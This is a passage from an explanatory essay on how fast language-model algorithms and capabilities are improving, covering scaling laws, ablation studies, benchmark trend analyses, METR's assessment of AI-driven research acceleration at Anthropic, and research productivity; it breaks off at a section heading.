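A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. Under their formula, a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so the same developer should use about 3.2 times as much of each. This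 is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Kaplan's group went wrong partly because they used small models and left some parameters out of their count.

The mistake wasted little compute at first. According to the MIT team's formula, correcting it cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody fixed it sooner because it hardly mattered until training runs became enormous, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

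### Testing small changes

The MIT team began with ablations, which test what a component contributes by removing or reverting it. They replaced one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a stable range gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser gave 1.67, a better way of representing word order gave 1.44, and the version of Shazeer's unexplained function that many developers now use gave 1.17.

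The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team reverted four components together to imitate a transformer from 2017, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, though the product of the separate losses was 3.55. Including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

The team compares putting an old component into a modern network to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Old components may work better with other old components. If so, replacing one modern part with an older one exaggerates how much the modern part contributed, and multiplying many published improvements together will give too large a total.

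Some methods were too hard to test at this size, so the team used other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs. These designs split parts of a network into many experts and use only a few of them for each token. Even with these estimates included, the total gain was about 76-fold, 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure.

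### How the gap widens with compute

The ablations used a single small scale, so the team next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text and fitted a scaling law to each design. The law's exponent, b, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's. The transformer's advantage therefore more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

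The imitation 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve is almost parallel to the modern transformer's. In these experiments, six years of changes to the transformer improved efficiency by roughly the same modest factor at every size.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The shares in the table are based on logarithms because the gains multiply.

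| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team thinks the gap could come from better data, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in their curves. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years. The same ideas would therefore have produced very different rates of software progress for a student with one chip and a company with a data centre.

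### Extending the curves 100,000-fold

The largest LSTMs in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curve across about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in the Epoch AI essay, and the total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. The total has also changed between versions of the paper, and the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. Today's models are even further from the scale of the experiments. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost ten billion times as much as the largest of these LSTMs.

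The curves fit the experimental results very closely, so the more serious worry is that the LSTMs weren't tuned as well as they could have been. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the factor of 352.

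Sanderson and colleagues provide a partial check at intermediate scales by comparing training compute in the original transformer paper, which tested translation. One strong earlier system had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a transformer that did at least as well used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. A larger transformer performed similarly to a group of convolutional networks that had used about 50 times as much compute. The MIT curves give a 77-fold advantage, approximately, at 2017 compute levels. The translation comparisons involve a different task and some rivals that weren't LSTMs, so they can't confirm the exact number, but they make a large advantage at that scale believable. The factor of 352 has no similar check, because developers had largely abandoned ordinary LSTMs by 2023.

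### Ideas that need large machines

Sanderson and colleagues call innovations compute-dependent if most of their benefit appears at large scales, and compute-independent if they help about equally at every scale. They tested several on small versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5, compared with the MIT figure of 1.33 for a different set of changes, but one of the three, FlashAttention, reduces calculation time but not FLOP. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller networks worse and had little net effect on larger ones. That trend fits the theory but doesn't show a benefit at large scales, so the classification depends mainly on other people's results.

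Henry Josephson, one of the team, estimated that compute-dependent advances accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he acknowledges that nearly all the examples they found were the transformer and designs based on it.

Mixture-of-experts may also be scale-dependent. The MIT team counted it as a constant twofold saving, whereas Sanderson and colleagues put it at about sevenfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that found the saving grows with compute. One estimated a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the MIT total is too low and scale-dependent changes account for an even larger share of the gains.

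Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. Multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs, seemed to offer little because researchers tested it on models that already fit in memory. It became important when models grew. Forethought argues that larger experiments make good ideas easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies whether AI could speed up AI research, objected that researchers can often extrapolate from smaller tests. Josephson replied that the "small" tests at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. If Josephson is right, some of the growth in ideas results from growth in compute, and no accounting method can fully separate the two.

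### Measured progress with no new ideas

Scale-dependence makes it hard to infer the rate of new ideas from efficiency. Byrnes imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their models. Suppose the transformer is 20 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 200 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Nobody has had a new idea since 2018, and efficiency shows no progress when measured against the 2018 transformer, but it has grown tenfold in seven years when measured against the LSTM, or about 39% a year (10^(1/7) ≈ 1.39).

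The MIT team finds the same thing with its own curves. If developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold. The comparison with an LSTM measures how much the transformer, an idea from 2017, helps now. To find out whether anyone has improved on that idea, researchers need to compare each new method with a recent one.

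A statistical study can avoid this problem if it has enough models of the same size from different years. In practice, the largest models are also the newest, so it is hard to separate the effects of date and scale.

The same effect can make software progress appear to accelerate when only the growth in compute has sped up. If compute grew tenfold a year instead of 4.1-fold, then under the MIT relationship the measured gain over an LSTM would grow by about 120% a year instead of 63%.

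### Better data as a rival explanation

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain came instead from better training data. Early language models learned from lightly cleaned web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate synthetic data with other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had over a billion dollars in revenue in 2025. Distillation can also save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting what it took to train the larger model.

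Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching recipes over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

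As in the ablations, the separate gains didn't multiply. Their product is about 44, but the joint improvement was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 2024 study's estimate of roughly threefold a year. Patel and Han say their models may be too small to benefit from scale-dependent changes, and that other benchmarks could give very different results. One large collection, the Pile, did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection, probably because its scientific papers, patents and computer code didn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

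Data may also matter less at larger scales. Poor text wastes the limited capacity of a small network, whereas a large network can absorb much more. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows and that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. So Patel and Han's experiments may overstate the role of data in the largest models, and may understate the role of design. Patel and Han also think that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in a comparison of small runs.

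Data and scale-dependence partly explain different measurements. The 2024 study measured how well models predicted fixed collections of text, and Byrnes expects better data to matter more for benchmarks and practical tasks than for that kind of prediction. Data is therefore a stronger candidate for explaining the faster progress estimated from benchmarks. Ho adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence can't easily explain.

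Better data counts as a new idea only in some cases. One of the recent text collections uses a trained program to predict which pages will improve a model, a method other researchers can learn from. Paying doctors to write thousands of worked answers may improve a model just as much, but it adds little to our understanding of how learning works.

### Checking the total with nanochat

Byrnes divides software progress into five categories. The first is improvements to the learning algorithm, which he thinks have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer. The second is methods that let models handle long passages, though he can't estimate how much these methods have helped. The third is optimisations for particular chips and training setups, and the fourth is better data. The fifth is changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training models to reason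 at length, follow people's preferences or work with images.

He thinks optimisations are easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, and the connections between them become a bottleneck that cuts the rate to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times faster, but an outsider would see only more chips running at 60%. Anyone who counts the extra chips at 60% and then adds a 1.5-fold software gain has counted the engineers' work twice. Optimisations are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its maximum speed.

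As a check, Byrnes used Karpathy's small chatbot project, nanochat. OpenAI spent about 43,000 dollars training GPT-2 in 2019, by Karpathy's estimate. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for 73 dollars, about one six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
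| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the total comes from actual costs. Byrnes chose the other numbers to show that his account could fit that total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. If his numbers are right, software of all kinds became about 1.9 times as efficient each year, but learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year. Patel and Han's experiment, seven months later, gives his guess some support. They also found a larger gain from data than from models. Their factors were 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models over six years, compared with his 8 and 5 over seven.

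### Testing new methods at last year's compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a measurement that would remove most of the reference-point problem. He asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on how much new methods help without extra compute.

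In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the scaling law for its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. But the 2026 methods may have done so well partly because the company tried them on a larger run.

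Davidson's alternative is to train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at the 2025 compute level is 2.5, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 came from the larger scale.

Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much. The problem is much worse in a study that compares today's models with an LSTM. Davidson's guess may well be right, but outsiders can't check it unless the companies publish their results. Tadepalli, whose results depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, also calls for better data on the leading models.

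Davidson's measure would miss ideas that need more compute than last year's models used. A method that slightly harms a model at 10²⁵ FLOP but greatly helps one at 10²⁷ would look like a failure. Companies could fix this by reporting the gain at both scales. They would also need to test new methods on old data, as Patel and Han did, to separate better algorithms from better text. Repeating these tests every year would produce something close to the series that Kurzweil and Allen lacked.

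### How often important ideas arrive

The experiments suggest that important ideas about training language models were rare up to 2023. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that the MIT team could explain, and the Chinchilla correction came five years later. Mixture-of-experts might be a third, though its basic idea dates from 1991. Each of the other changes the team tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Steady growth in compute could therefore produce a smooth trend in efficiency even without a steady supply of new ideas. Nothing in these results indicates that ideas were arriving faster in 2023 than in 2017, but two or three large advances are too few to establish a rate or show whether it changed.

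The most useful new evidence would be a well-tuned set of LSTMs trained with 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP. If their curve were nearly as steep as the transformer's, the factor of 352 would be much smaller, and many smaller innovations would have to account for much more of the progress. Comparing the 2017 transformer with a modern one at a much larger scale would test how much later improvements to the transformer contributed. The MIT team found an efficiency gain of only 1.33 times between them, but if the gain grew to 50 or 100 times in large models, later researchers would deserve far more credit.

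Progress since 2023 could also look different. In 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A new method as important as the transformer could cause this, but so could a large increase in compute or much better training data for programming. Running OpenAI's 2026 methods on its 2025 data, with 2025 amounts of compute, would help show which of these was responsible.

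## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before

A capability trend combines the effects of new ideas, better data, bigger training runs, and longer computation when someone uses the model, so it can't isolate the effect of ideas the way an experiment can. But if capability starts to improve faster while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, something else must have sped up.

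### The bend in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's working version of the scale in the Rosetta Stone study. On this scale, 60% on a hard test counts for more than 60% on an easy one. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models. Nobody knows whether a point means the same amount of improvement all along the scale, which is the interval-scale problem again.

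To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set records. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

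A bent line has more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone isn't evidence of a bend. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, correct for this by adding a penalty for each adjustable number, and lower is better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. By Epoch AI's calculation, the BIC difference favours a bend by 5.7 to 1, so someone who initially thought both equally likely should end up about 85% sure of a bend. Epoch AI also refitted both lines to 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The bent line scored better in 80 to 90% of them, depending on the score used, and the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

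These odds compare only two descriptions, and Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve that steepens continuously. The individual scores are also more uneven than two straight lines suggest. Between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by almost 17 points, or more than 13 a year. It rose by only about 1.5 points over the next 13 months, then by nearly 27 points by November 2025, or about 16.5 a year. The slow rate before the bend therefore averages a fast stretch and a lull, and some of the acceleration may be a return to an earlier pace. The early scores are too uncertain to tell. GLaM's score is 109, with a range from 89 to 116.

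### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to four measures of AI capabilities. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date and scored its predictions for the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. This penalises flexible curves that fit noise in the earlier data. They also tried filling in the days between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

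Progress had accelerated on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the form of the acceleration is unclear.

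Allowing for a jump may also explain why the earlier analysis put the bend five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The release falls just outside the 90% interval for the bend's date, which ends on 19 August. The earlier analysis used two lines that had to meet, which can't show a jump, so it may have fitted the reasoning models by placing the bend too early.

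The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning programs, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI corrected the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the best achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% is halfway between them and counts as 50%. A single straight line predicted the corrected results best. As a possible explanation, Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on work under such tight limits. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

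### How long a task models can finish

METR measures the capability of AI models by giving them a large set of tasks that people have also done. It rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often at long ones. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person does in two hours.

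METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. A revision in early 2026, with more long tasks, gave a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or 8-fold growth a year. In Epoch AI's published copy of METR's data, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 14 months later. That is a doubling every 3.9 months, consistent with the faster rate. The fall from seven months to four is acceleration, but growth is fast and steady, not accelerating, if the doubling time then stays at four months.

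METR updated the measure again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

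In the older data, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20, so a few months' change in the doubling time could easily be noise. Horizons would also be too long if models had seen solutions to the tasks in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in an earlier version of the test, and 11 of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions. This would produce a false acceleration only if newer models had seen more of the solutions than older ones had, which is possible but hard for outsiders to check.

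### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmarks lag behind what companies have in their laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the pace within a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would have. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

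Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. AI companies do, however, give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

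The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers its unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

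The figure of 1.9 depends on how the data are analysed. With other reasonable choices, METR got figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores may reflect real ability better than the combined scores do.

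Readers can't check which is right, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material, including details of bottlenecks, important intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. Losing those estimates matters a lot here, because a company's own records would reveal much more about the pace of software progress than a benchmark index can. Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to read it.

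### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other resources.

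Anthropic wrote in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

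By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That is a fair reading of METR's best guess, particularly since METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of the current speed-up. But the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 with a wider set of models, so it can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's figure covers well-specified tasks.

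### One jump or a steeper line

METR's published chart of AECI scores can be interpreted in more than one way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored well above its existing Opus models. A sudden jump like this can make a trend look steeper even if progress before and after it is no faster than usual. The estimated speedup also depends heavily on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. Using scores available that April, a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gives an estimate that Anthropic's progress became 1.86 times as fast as before, while a bend at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, gives an estimate of 4.28 times.

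The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single step up. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores kept climbing steeply after the step. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart in several ways and took a position between the two. One jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to make use of it, the factor is 1.69. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying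 models, so they may add less independent evidence than they seem to. On this reading, Anthropic has recently been progressing about twice as fast as before, but for much of 2026 the factor was closer to 1.5. The uncertainty around each score is large enough that a single straight line might be correct after all.

The difference between a jump and a lasting change of slope matters when looking for growth in ideas, because a jump could come from one unusually large training run. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times larger. Such a run brings future progress forward, but a company can't keep increasing its compute that quickly. Todd also considers whether the jump was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a period behind its rivals. A lasting change of slope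 is much harder to explain in any of these ways.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, because mathematicians chose them long before anyone trained a model to solve them and no model can have memorised the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved many such problems in the few months before December 2026. These include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with internal Claude models.

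In October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. The proofs cover 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI systems. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most didn't come from searching for one lucky case. On average, each result took about three hours of the computation available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber, at a very rough cost of 100 to 1,000 dollars. The results therefore can't be explained by a giant computing effort on each problem, although OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get them.

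These solutions are strong evidence that models can now do something they couldn't do a year earlier. They are weaker evidence that models are improving faster, because steady improvement can produce a sudden burst of solutions. In a hypothetical example, models start at 0 and gain 10 points of ability every year, and a list contains 2 problems with difficulties between 0 and 10, 5 between 10 and 20, and 30 between 20 and 30. Models would solve 2 problems in the first year, 5 in the second and 30 in the third, even though they improved at a constant rate. A burst can also occur because companies can run a model on thousands of problems at once as soon as it is good enough, whereas human mathematicians have to choose a few.

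Each proof can add to the understanding of mathematics only once somebody has understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. Understanding the mathematics is different from understanding intelligence, however. Outsiders learned a lot about the mathematics but very little about how the model found it, because OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the proofs.

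### Training compute over the same periods

If faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration, the models themselves should show it. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 hour 50 minutes |
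| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 hours 17 minutes |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year and the time horizon doubled every six and a half months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year, yet the horizon doubled slightly faster, about every six months. GPT-5's compute is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of that range implies slower growth than before. Grok 4 used several times as much compute as GPT-5 but did not have a longer horizon.

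METR reached a similar conclusion about the later period from Anthropic's records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. dprkay wonders whether this applies only to the change in slope and not to the jump at Mythos.

If METR is right, software progress must have sped up by more than capability did, because all the extra growth had to come from software. Cotra estimates that software would have to progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to progress twice as fast. In the invented example used earlier, compute grows 4-fold and software efficiency 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If equal multiples of effective compute add equal numbers of points to the index, doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 12 × 12 = 144-fold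 a year. With compute still growing 4-fold, software efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of 3-fold. It has to grow about 8-fold if capability is progressing 1.4 times as fast, and just under 4-fold if capability is progressing 1.1 times as fast. Depending on METR's analysis choices, the increase in software progress could therefore be anywhere from slight to enormous.

Training compute also excludes the extra computation that reasoning models do when people use them. That computation produced some of the improvement since 2024 that appears in the table to have needed no added computing power.

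### Reasoning training and checkable tasks

Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the acceleration in 2024. It rewards a model for reaching correct answers, which teaches it to work through long problems in steps. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used only about 18% more training compute than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for V3. The ranges for the two horizons overlap a lot, but R1's longer horizon fits Epoch AI's finding that the first reasoning models brought a jump in capabilities.

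One innovation can raise both the level and the slope of a capability trend. The level rises when developers first use the method, and the slope stays steeper while they put more compute into it. Capabilities can therefore grow faster over two years without ideas arriving any faster. The benchmark trends can't separate these effects, because developers lengthened the models' reasoning, used more reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer in the same few months. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning may already take up so much of training compute that its share can't double again. If its expansion was the main source of the faster trend, progress should slow unless developers find something else. Continued acceleration after that point would be much better evidence that useful ideas are arriving faster. Even then, the ideas might be methods that work for reasons nobody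 can explain, which wouldn't be conceptual gains.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study come mostly from those two fields. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

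Success on tidy tasks may also transfer poorly to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

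These comparisons are evidence against a general acceleration, since a broad advance in understanding how to build intelligent systems should help with messy work too. But METR's judgement tasks measure only how good models are now, and models that are poor at such work might still be improving at it faster than before. METR could check by giving the same tasks to models from 2023 and 2024, if developers still offer them.

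## Progress per unit of research effort

Even if software progress has sped up, ideas may not have become easier to find, because AI companies are also putting far more people and computing power into finding them. Suppose 100 researchers double a method's efficiency in one year, 200 double it again the next year, and 400 double it again the year after. The rate of progress is constant, but the third doubling takes four times as much work as the first. Research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by research effort, has therefore fallen by three quarters.

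### Moore's law at eighteen times the effort

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured progress per unit of research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

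Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Growth stayed near 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a fall of nearly 7% a year, or by half about every ten years. Chip designers had better computers every year, which is the feedback Kurzweil relied on, but each doubling still took more research effort.

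Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and individual companies. They found that it had halved about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

Their measure of effort is open to several objections. Chip companies also spend research money on lower power use, higher speed and new kinds of product, so attributing all of it to transistor density overstates the cost of each doubling. Rival companies may also duplicate each other's research. If duplication has grown, output per researcher will fall even if ideas are no harder to find.

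The choice of output measure matters even more. Chip density grew about 3 million-fold over the 43 years, so each researcher in 2014 added over 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. Research productivity falls only when output is measured as percentage growth. That measure is reasonable for chips, because buyers care about proportional improvements, but a fall in it doesn't show that each researcher learned less.

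### Why a value of 1 matters

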